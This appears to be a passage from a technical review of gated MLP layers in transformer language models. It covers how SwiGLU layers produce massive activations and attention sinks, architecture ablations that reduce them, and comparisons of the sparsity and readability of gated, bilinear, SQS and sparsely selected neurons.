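If t becomes large and negative instead, the sum runs over neurons with g_ij < 0. A neuron's coefficient is g_ij u_ij times the length of its down vector. If one neuron has a much larger coefficient than the others, the output points along that neuron's down vector. If that vector also has only a few large entries, the output has massive activations.

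Their main example is Llama-3.2-1B, in which the second layer's MLP adds the spike. In one of their random five-token sequences, the first token's input to that MLP was 8.8 in channel 894 and less than 2 in magnitude in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894. Only the first token developed massive activations, which can reach about 400 in this model.

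The same channel stands out in the weights. For channel 894, neuron 1417's squared coefficient is 0.9998 of the sum of all squared coefficients. The coefficients of the other 8,191 neurons form a vector whose length is only about 1.4 percent of the size of neuron 1417's coefficient. When Mao and colleagues repeated the calculation for all 2,048 input channels, channel 894 had the most concentrated coefficients. In this model, a scan of the weights would have found the channel without running any text.

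They also tested the layer on random vectors drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Swapping the largest value in a vector with the value in channel 894 produced massive activations in the output, but moving it to channel 0 or channel 1742 did not. This is causal evidence that the layer is especially sensitive to channel 894, although the test compared that channel with only two others.

Mao and colleagues compared the inputs of first and second tokens to find the channel in the five other models they examined. The table lists each model's channel, the sign of the value that triggers the spike, and the dominant neurons. The last two columns give the results of repeating Sun, Canziani and colleagues' test of SiLU on first tokens. Both numbers would be 1 if SiLU left the gate readings unchanged.

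| Model | Channel | Sign | Dominant neurons | Cosine before and after SiLU | Length after / before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 310 | + | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 894 | + | 1417 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 717 | + | 2427, 198 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 2 | − | 0, 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1395 | − | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| QwQ-32B | 4626 | − | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

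Neuron 7890, which has the super weight, appears again for LLaMA-2-7B. Most models have two or three dominant neurons, whose down vectors have similar shapes. They are similar partly because of how Mao and colleagues selected them. They started with the neurons that had the three largest coefficients and kept only those whose down vectors had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9 with the first token's actual output.

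### What the SiLU test measures

Mao and colleagues conclude from the last two columns that treating SiLU as the identity is approximately valid only in LLaMA-2-7B. But the test covers thousands of gate readings at once, whereas a spike depends on one to three neurons. Suppose a layer has 8,192 neurons. The one that produces the spike has a gate reading of 20, and the others are split between 1 and −1. SiLU leaves the reading of 20 virtually unchanged but shrinks the others. The cosine is then 0.90 and the length ratio 0.58, close to the values for LLaMA-3.2-1B. The layer would fail the test even though the approximation is excellent for the neuron that produces the spike.

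The formula that Mao and colleagues derive also treats SiLU as the identity for any neuron whose gate the large input opens. For a dominant neuron with a large positive gate reading, both accounts give the same contribution, (g·x)(u·x)d. The accounts differ on neurons with closed gates, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues include at full strength and Mao and colleagues drop. In the two Qwen models (QwQ-32B is also from this family), SiLU shortens the gate vector by over 80 percent, so a bilinear approximation would include many neurons that are closed. These neurons affect the spike only if they have sizeable down weights in the spike channels. Comparing the output in those channels with and without SiLU would test the approximation more directly than comparing whole gate vectors.

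The accounts also predict different results when the input changes sign. A quadratic form has the same value at x and −x, but a SwiGLU neuron that is open at x is nearly closed at −x. Mao and colleagues observed this asymmetry when they overwrote channel 894 of the first token in ten ordinary sentences. The massive activations were present when they set the channel to 25 and absent when they set it to −25. If the spike depended only on the square of the channel's value, it would have been about eight times as large at −25 as at the normal value of 8.8. The eigenvector alone therefore doesn't determine which inputs cause a spike, and we also need its sign relative to the gate vector. This is consistent with Sun, Canziani and colleagues' analysis, which covers spike tokens as they occur in text.

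### A channel or a direction

The same experiment raises doubts about whether a single channel controls the spike. Mao and colleagues measured how much attention the first token received in the next layer, averaged over heads and positions. The share was 0.89 with channel 894 at its normal value, stayed near that level at every value down to −2.5, and fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. So the attention sink remained even when the first token had the same value in channel 894 as an ordinary token.

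Attention is a crude measure of the spike's size, because normalisation hides most differences in it. Still, other channels must be contributing. If the sink disappears when neuron 1417's gate closes, the other channels add as much to its gate reading as a value of 2.5 to 7.5 in channel 894 would, which is between about a fifth and nearly half of the reading on a normal input. Channel 894 is then the largest part of a direction that the neuron detects, which is closer to Sun, Canziani and colleagues' description. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some models may need an explanation involving several channels.

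Some of the difference comes from how the two studies treat the RMSNorm gains. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the gains into the weight matrices, whereas Mao and colleagues measure the input after RMSNorm has applied them. A large gain on one channel therefore appears as part of the amplifying weights in the first study and as a large input value in the second.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that these gains favour the first token. In Qwen3-4B, the spike appears at the MLP of layer 7. After the normalisation that precedes this MLP, the first token's vector is much longer than the other tokens' vectors. All the vectors have the same length before the gains are applied, so the gains must cause the difference. The first token's vector is also more concentrated than the others in the channels with the largest gains.

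When Shi and colleagues removed this normalisation step, the massive activation remained but was much smaller. When they removed the MLP instead, a massive activation still appeared in the middle layers but gradually disappeared in deeper ones. They conclude that the MLP generates and sustains the spike, but a value in the residual stream persists by default. The result suggests that another part of the model can also produce a spike, though later layers may not handle that spike in the usual way.

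### Why the first token triggers the layer

The MLP weights determine which direction the layer amplifies, but earlier layers determine which tokens' representations align with that direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested every vocabulary item in the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models and found that between 98.4 and 99.9 percent became spike tokens. Most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their starting values, probably because they seldom occurred in training. The items that spiked in the first position rarely did so at later positions.

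The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to its normalised vector in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this map moves first tokens towards the direction that the MLP layer amplifies. A linear map can do this for almost every token in the vocabulary only if the vectors it receives share some component. The exceptions fit this explanation, because embeddings that barely changed during training might lack that component.

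Full stops and line breaks can also reach the same direction at later positions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the embeddings of these tokens are nearly parallel to the vector of RMSNorm gains in early layers, which makes their normalised vectors unusually long. In many attention heads, such a token then attends mainly to itself, so those heads process it much like a first token.

### Retraining with other architectures

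Studying a mechanism in a trained model doesn't show which design choices led to it, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one feature at a time. They report training the baseline on 100 billion tokens, but the steps and batch size in their appendix multiply to only 10 billion. The table shows some of the runs. A head counts as a sink head if it gives, on average, more than 30 percent of its attention to some token in the first half of a 64-token sequence.

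| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalise the output of each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, but normalise only queries and keys on input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace normalisation with DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Fixed gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
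| Compute the loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Normalising each block's output limits how much the block can add to the stream. At a width of 4,096, no entry of a normalised vector can exceed 64 before the gains scale it. Normalising the outputs reduced the largest activation by 86 percent and slightly improved perplexity. The reduction fits the earlier results for Gemma-2, which also normalises its MLP outputs.

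Normalising only the inputs to the queries and keys nearly eliminated the spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues take this as confirmation that spikes exist mainly to influence queries and keys. However, the other parts of each layer in this variant read the residual stream without normalisation, so a spike would reach them at full size. Training would then strongly favour weights that avoid spikes, which could also explain the result.

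DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that squashes each entry separately. A large value in one channel no longer shrinks the others, so a spike cannot make different tokens' vectors nearly identical. The model with DynamicTanh had more sink heads than the baseline but much smaller spikes, which shows that attention sinks don't require massive activations.

### Gates and residual connections that reduce spikes

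A gate on the attention output reduces massive activations, which is the opposite of what a gate in the MLP does. It multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token's vector, so a head can contribute almost nothing without attending to a sink. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' runs, this gate removed most sinks and reduced the largest activation by 95 percent. A gate with a fixed value left most sinks in place. The researchers say that fixed gates also fail to suppress massive activations, but the largest activation fell by half with a fixed gate.

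Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, cite earlier work in which such a gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. In their own training comparison, models without the gate concentrated attention on the first token and developed an unusually dominant vector for it. The gate greatly weakened both effects. The paper connects this to a theory that a token receiving much of the attention also receives much of the gradient, and that a massive activation may be the model's response. RMSNorm divides gradients by the length of the incoming vector, so a very long vector would protect the token from large updates.

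The run trained with loss only on later positions is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this theory. It had far fewer sink heads than the baseline, but its largest activation was ten times as large. This evidence is limited because Sun, Canziani and colleagues counted sink heads on 64-token sequences, and this model's loss never covered such early positions.

Changing how layers add their outputs to the stream can also prevent spikes. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single residual stream with several parallel ones. Each layer updates a stream s with its output F by computing (1 − β)s + βF, where β is a learned gate that depends on the stream and was mostly below 0.1. With a β of 0.05, a layer would have to output 20,000 in a channel to add 1,000 to it, and every later update would shrink the added amount.

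The tested models had up to 36 layers and 770 million parameters. The ordinary pre-norm baseline developed massive activations after layer 7, while the gated streams had no notable ones. Attention Residuals, an existing design in which each layer reads a weighted average of earlier outputs instead of their sum, had no notable ones either. Both designs had lower validation loss than the baseline, so massive activations are not necessary for good predictions at this scale.

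### Spikes without gated MLP layers

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained models with different MLP layers, keeping the baseline's normalisation:

| MLP design | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GELU, ungated | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| One linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| None, extra attention layers instead | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

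All four models had activations far above the usual range, so massive activations require neither gating nor an MLP layer. A single SwiGLU or GELU layer can produce most of a massive activation, whereas linear and attention-only models build theirs up over several layers and reach less than a fifth of the size.

SwiGLU's largest activation was 13 percent larger than GELU's, which is only weak evidence that gating makes spikes bigger. Doubling the training tokens changed the SwiGLU model's spike by a factor of two, and removing weight decay changed it by a factor of three. Only one run was reported for each design, so the difference could easily come from something other than the gate.

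The comparison with GELU also shows that spikes of nearly this size don't require the quadratic mechanism. The GELU model's spike was almost as large, even though a GELU neuron's activation grows only in proportion to its reading once that reading is large. Training must have found other weights that amplify enough without squaring. Zheng and colleagues' baseline is an intermediate case. Its MLP layers are ungated, but their activation function is the square of ReLU, so each neuron squares a single reading. A gated neuron with parallel gate and up vectors does nearly the same by multiplying two proportional readings.

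Squaring does make large values more likely in general. *PowLU* (2026) points out that SwiGLU's output grows like the square of a large input, and proposes a replacement activation function that grows more slowly. In pre-training runs with models of up to 124 billion parameters, the replacement performed competitively, with fewer loss spikes and a lower rate of outliers than SwiGLU. These outliers are large activations of any kind, not necessarily massive activations on first tokens, and they matter for training in low-precision number formats.

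In a SwiGLU model, gating determines the form of the spike. The gate and up projections read nearly parallel directions, so their product grows with the square of the input, and SiLU limits the spike to inputs with one sign along the trigger direction. Changing normalisation, attention or the residual connection reduced the largest activations far more than replacing SwiGLU with GELU did, so whether a large spike develops at all depends more on those components than on gating.

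## Trained comparisons of gated layers and simpler ones

When Sun, Canziani and colleagues retrained a SwiGLU model with GELU layers, its massive activations barely shrank. Researchers can also compare trained models to measure how much harder a gated layer is to interpret than an ungated one, and how much performance a model loses with a more interpretable layer.

### Counting what an analyst has to describe

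To describe a neuron fully, we have to say which directions it reads and what it does for each combination of signs.

| Neuron | Directions read | Sign combinations | Combinations with an output of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GELU | 1 | 2 | none |
| ReGLU | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| SwiGLU | 2 | 4 | none |
| Bilinear | 2 | 4 | none |

A gated neuron takes about twice as much description as an ungated one, because it reads two directions instead of one and has four sign combinations instead of two. A whole gated layer needs only a third more description than an ungated layer with the same number of weights, because it has a third fewer neurons. In Shazeer's test model, the gated layer has 2,048 neurons, which read 4,096 directions and have 8,192 sign combinations in total. The ungated layer has 3,072 neurons, which read 3,072 directions and have 6,144 sign combinations.

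The last column matters because an explanation of one token can leave out any neuron whose output is zero. With SiLU on the gate, almost every neuron adds something to every token, so the analyst has to decide which contributions are small enough to ignore.

### How many neurons matter on one token

*ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) measured the length of the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream and dropped neurons whose vectors were shorter than a threshold. In LLaMA-2-7B, dropping 70 percent of the neurons on each token removed a combined vector about a fifth as long as the layer's output. Average benchmark performance fell by about 1 percent, and by more than 5 percent when 95 percent of the neurons were dropped.

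Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later got a similar result in *Prox* by ranking neurons by activation size. They kept only the 30 percent of neurons with the largest product of SiLU value and up reading, and perplexity rose by less than 3 percent in most of the released models they tested. So SwiGLU layers are only somewhat sparse in practice. In a layer with 14,336 neurons, 30 percent is about 4,300 neurons per token, whereas the TopK transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained used 64 features.

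Zhang and colleagues also trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens to compare activation functions, keeping the parameter count, data and other settings the same. The SwiGLU model was the least sparse. For any share of neurons dropped, it lost more of its layers' output than the models with ReLU, ReGLU or squared ReLU. The model with squared ReLU, which is ungated, lost the least. When 95 percent of its neurons were dropped, the norm of the lost output was about a fifth of the full output's norm, close to half the figure for ReLU and ReGLU.

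ReGLU's exact zeros don't make it as sparse as squared ReLU or make its active neurons easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the layer's input which neurons would be active, and it was less accurate on both gated models than on both ungated ones. This could be because a gated neuron's output depends on two dot products with the input instead of one, but they did not test this.

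LLaMA-2 models from 7 to 70 billion parameters were about equally sparse with their original SwiGLU layers. Zhang and colleagues used further training to convert the models to ReGLU, which uses ReLU on the gate, and among these converted versions the larger models were sparser.

### Whether the gate selects the neurons

The name "gate" suggests that the gate reading determines whether a neuron contributes to the layer's output. In *SGA-Sparse*, Yin and Li (2026) tested how well each factor alone identifies the neurons that matter. For each token, they kept only the neurons with the largest SiLU values of the gate reading, or only those with the largest up readings.

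In pretrained models, the up reading was a much better guide than the gate to which neurons to keep. Selecting neurons in LLaMA-3.2-3B by up reading gave an average accuracy 12.9 percentage points higher than selecting by gate when a quarter of the neurons were kept, and 9.8 points higher when 15 percent were kept. An analyst who looks only at the gate to find the active neurons would therefore miss many that matter.

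Yin and Li explain that a neuron with a small gate value can still be important if its up reading is large. For example, selecting neurons by gate value would tend to drop OLMo-7B's "again" neuron in its clearest pattern. But the experiment doesn't separate negative gate readings from small positive ones, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from SiLU's dip below zero.

The order reversed when the models were trained with the selection in place. After 10 billion tokens, selecting neurons by gate did as well as selecting them by up reading when a quarter were kept, and 1.5 points better when 15 percent were kept. A SwiGLU gate can evidently learn to act as a switch, but ordinary pretraining doesn't make it a reliable one.

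This kind of training also produces exact zeros, because the model skips the unselected neurons. Yin and Li trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters for about 30 billion tokens, with 15 or 25 percent of neurons active. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 0.2 to 2.7 points lower than for the original models.

This probably understates how much sparsity hurts performance, since the original models did not get the extra training. The 1-billion-parameter sparse model scored 67.4 percent on ARC-Easy with a quarter of its neurons active, compared with 60.4 percent for the original, so the new data must have helped, but its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 9.7 to 12.4. With 15 percent active, a layer of 14,336 neurons still uses about 2,150 on each token. Yin and Li did not examine whether these neurons are easier to interpret.

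### What a bilinear layer costs the model

Shazeer's 2020 comparison was the first evidence that removing the function on the gate raises a transformer's loss only slightly. After full pretraining, the average loss on held-out text was 1.677 with ReLU layers, 1.648 with bilinear layers and 1.636 with SwiGLU. Bilinear layers gave about 70 percent of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. His models were small by current standards, with a residual stream 768 wide.

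Pearce and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with six-layer transformers of about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. They compared the models after the same number of passes through the data, and again after the same training time.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

When trained on the same amount of data, the bilinear model had a loss 0.016 higher than SwiGLU's, or about 1.6 percent higher perplexity. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6 percent less data. When the models were trained for the same amount of time, the difference almost disappeared, because bilinear layers skip the activation function and process more text per hour. Pearce and colleagues say the results held at all the model sizes they tried, but they report figures for only this one.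 They warn that more efficient code could remove the bilinear model's speed advantage.

Timings in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) suggest that the advantage shrinks in larger models. Abohwo and Mosen timed one forward and backward pass through a single gated layer with different functions on the gate. The table shows their results for a batch of 2,048 inputs.

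| Width | SwiGLU | Bilinear | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.560 ms | 0.511 ms | 9% |
| 512 | 1.429 ms | 1.343 ms | 6% |
| 1,024 | 5.130 ms | 5.028 ms | 2% |
| 2,048 | 16.976 ms | 16.676 ms | 2% |

The computation needed for matrix multiplication grows with the square of the width, while the computation needed to apply SiLU grows only in proportion to the width. Pearce and colleagues compared models with a width of 512. At a width of 4,096, which is common in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the time saved by omitting SiLU would probably not make up for needing 6 percent more data.

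The largest test of a bilinear language model is the conversion of TinyLlama-1.1B, which started from pretrained SwiGLU weights, so it doesn't show how well a bilinear model of that size would perform if trained from scratch.

Squared ReLU is another candidate for a simpler layer. A squared ReLU neuron is a ReGLU neuron whose gate and up vectors are the same, so its activation depends on a single input direction and is zero when the input's projection onto that direction is negative. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, squared ReLU trailed the gated models in the middle of training but had caught up by 100 billion tokens, while plain ReLU stayed behind throughout. At 1.3 billion parameters, then, a model matched SwiGLU with one input direction per neuron instead of two. However, the interaction matrices of a bilinear layer don't carry over exactly, because squared ReLU equals the square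 of its input only when that input is non-negative.

### Signed Quadratic Shrink

Abohwo and Mosen wanted a gate function that would perform like SwiGLU while keeping the readable eigenvectors of bilinear layers. They started from the square of a single reading, whose slope is tiny for small readings and very large for big ones. To correct both problems, they added a small shift c and divided by a term that grows with the reading. Their gate function, Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS), is

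σ(z) = sign(z) · (|z| − c) / (1 + (λ|z|)^p)^(1/p)

They set c to 0.01, λ to 0.5 and p to 1. The formula doesn't quite follow from their derivation, which begins with (|z| + c)² − c². This equals |z|(|z| + 2c), so factoring out |z| should leave |z| + 2c, but they print |z| − c. With c at 0.01 the difference hardly matters, except that the printed function has the wrong sign when |z| is less than 0.01.

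With these settings, SQS compares with the other gates as follows:

| Gate reading | SwiGLU | Bilinear | SQS |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.0005 | −10 | −1.67 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −2 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 10 | 1.67 |

SQS treats positive and negative readings alike and never exceeds 2 in magnitude. Like a bilinear layer without biases, an SQS layer gives the same output for x and −x. But its neurons never switch off, and all four sign combinations are equally strong, so negative gate readings are harder to ignore than in SwiGLU.

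The layer is also no longer quadratic, so the eigendecomposition is not exact. If we ignore SQS when computing interaction matrices, we overstate a neuron's activation by a factor of two when its gate reading is 2, and six when it is 10. The eigenvectors describe the layer well only if most gate readings are small or similar in size.

Abohwo and Mosen examined the eigenvectors of one-layer MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers trained with input noise. Viewed as images, the eigenvectors resembled the classes. Their cosine similarities with the eigenvectors of a bilinear model, averaged over five runs, were about 0.95 for the most important eigenvectors and never below 0.5 for the others. Abohwo and Mosen did not report the same comparison for SwiGLU. If the weights of a SwiGLU classifier gave similar images, the resemblance would reflect the task more than SQS. They also did not measure accuracy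 after removing the small eigenvectors, as Pearce and colleagues had done for bilinear classifiers.

The performance comparison used two-layer image classifiers and a four-layer language model with a residual stream only 128 dimensions wide. The table gives the final results for gated layers with each function applied to the gate.

| Function on the gate | MNIST loss | Fashion-MNIST loss | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | TinyStories loss |
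|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 0.143 | 0.567 | 84.6% | 1.9065 |
| ReLU | 0.131 | 0.532 | 84.2% | 1.9021 |
| SQS | 0.083 | 0.389 | 86.2% | 1.9020 |
| SiLU | 0.073 | 0.361 | 86.8% | 1.9042 |
| GELU | 0.068 | 0.360 | 86.8% | 1.9061 |

On the image tasks, SQS closed about 85 percent of the gap in loss between the bilinear layer and SwiGLU. Abohwo and Mosen write that SQS had the lowest final loss on these tasks, but their table shows lower losses for GELU and SiLU on both. On TinyStories, the final losses of all five models were within 0.005 of one another, and SQS's loss was 0.0001 lower than the ReLU gate's. They report repeated runs only for the image tasks, so the language results don't establish a ranking of the gates. SQS has matched SwiGLU only in a language model so small that every gate did about equally well.

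### Sparse selection with linear neurons

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, tried a different way of making the layer readable. His layer, sgatlin, has a very large number of neurons and uses only a few on each token. It computes a score for every neuron, keeps those with the highest scores and adds up

Σ (g_i·x)(u_i·x) d_i, over the selected neurons i

This is a bilinear layer with most of its neurons switched off. The score of neuron i, g_i·x, is linear in x. The neurons form 16 groups, and the layer selects eight from each, so 128 neurons are active for each token. In the largest models, these neurons hold less than 0.1 percent of the feedforward weights.

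Scoring so many neurons separately would take a lot of compute, so within each group of N neurons, the layer computes only 2√N partial scores and combines them in pairs, one pair for each neuron. For a group of 10,000 neurons, it computes 200 partial scores. Neurons that share a partial score tend to be active together.

Schug describes the selected neurons as a linear circuit, which is correct if we treat their scores as constants for the token. If we fix only the selection and let the scores vary, the layer is quadratic, and the algebra of bilinear layers applies exactly. Each output direction then has an interaction matrix built from 128 neurons, with at most 256 nonzero eigenvalues. As with SwiGLU, we still have to run the model to find out which neurons it selects.

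To test performance, Schug trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on SlimPajama, a large text dataset, at four compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. At each budget, he compared the best sgatlin model with the best models using GELU, SwiGLU, ordinary mixture-of-experts and PEER layers. PEER is an earlier design whose experts are also single neurons. Sgatlin achieved competitive perplexity at every budget, and Schug calls this an improvement in the abstract. He tuned the training settings on a SwiGLU model, which should, if anything, have favoured SwiGLU.

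Models matched on compute can still differ in size and speed. Sgatlin can use the same number of operations as a SwiGLU model but have far more parameters, all of which take up memory. Schug also notes that current hardware is optimised for dense matrix multiplication, so models that use the same number of operations may take different amounts of time to train. His compute budgets were also small. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining TinyLlama took over 3,000 times as much compute as his largest budget.

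In Schug's ablation, models with 1.2 billion parameters had lower perplexity without an activation function (18.19) than with Swish, GELU or ReLU applied to the neurons (20.64 to 21.09). Selecting neurons apparently supplies enough nonlinearity by itself.

### Factual recall in a small sgatlin model

Schug studied interpretability in a much smaller model trained on TinyStories, with four layers and a residual stream 256 wide. He recorded which neurons the model selected for each token, along with their scores, then looked for other tokens with similar records. In the third layer, the nearest matches for "dog" included "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse", and names matched other names. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and had no apparent connection in meaning. The method compares activations across text, so it doesn't show what can be read from the weights alone.

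He then tested whether the selection helps the model recall facts. He took pairs such as "turtle" and "slow" from the training stories and gave the model prompts like "The turtle was". He replaced the scores on one prompt with those from a prompt about a different noun, and computed the up readings as usual. This separates the effect of choosing and weighting the neurons from the effect of what passes through them, which is harder to do in a dense layer.

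The replacement moved the prediction partway towards the other noun's adjective. It had more effect at the noun than at the last word before the adjective, which suggests that the model retrieves the association as soon as it processes the noun. Replacing the scores in the second layer had the largest effect of any single layer, but replacing them in all four layers had a much larger effect. Schug calls the effects moderate and suggests that the embeddings may also store some of these simple facts.

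He did not run the same analysis on a SwiGLU model, so the study doesn't show that sgatlin is easier to interpret. Other evidence suggests it may be. Schug cites Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), who found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models tend to become less polysemantic as the models become sparser. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons devoted to single phrases much more often in a mixture-of-experts model than in dense ones.

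### Testing readability directly

To measure how much harder gated neurons are to interpret, we could train two language models that differ only in their MLP layers and score the neurons of both for interpretability. Zhang and colleagues published the checkpoints of four suitable 1.3-billion-parameter models, but compared them only on performance and efficiency. Nema and colleagues compared how separable skills are in gated and ungated networks, but not in language models. It is unclear whether anyone has scored the neurons of a matched gated and ungated pair, so the claim that gated neurons are harder to read still rests on a counting argument.

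Elhage, Hume and colleagues ran a test of this kind on ungated models in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). They replaced GELU with SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's pre-activation by its softmax over all the pre-activations in the layer. If one of four pre-activations is 4 and the others are 1, the first neuron's output is about 3.48 and the others are each about 0.04. If all four are 1, each output is 0.25. SoLU therefore favours features that use one neuron strongly over features spread across many. Evaluators who did not know which model a neuron came from found a quick, clear interpretation for 60 percent of SoLU neurons, compared with 35 percent of GELU neurons, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

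SoLU alone made the models worse at predicting text. Adding a LayerNorm after it restored performance, but LayerNorm rescales the whole vector, so it can also amplify a pattern of many weak activations. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to read by hiding others in such patterns, where they are harder to find than before.

The same could happen with any layer designed for readable neurons. Sgatlin discards the weak activations of unselected neurons, so it can't store features in them, but it can still spread a feature over the 128 neurons it selects. A matched comparison of gated and ungated models would therefore also need to remove the activations that evaluators can explain, then measure how well each model performs with only the rest.
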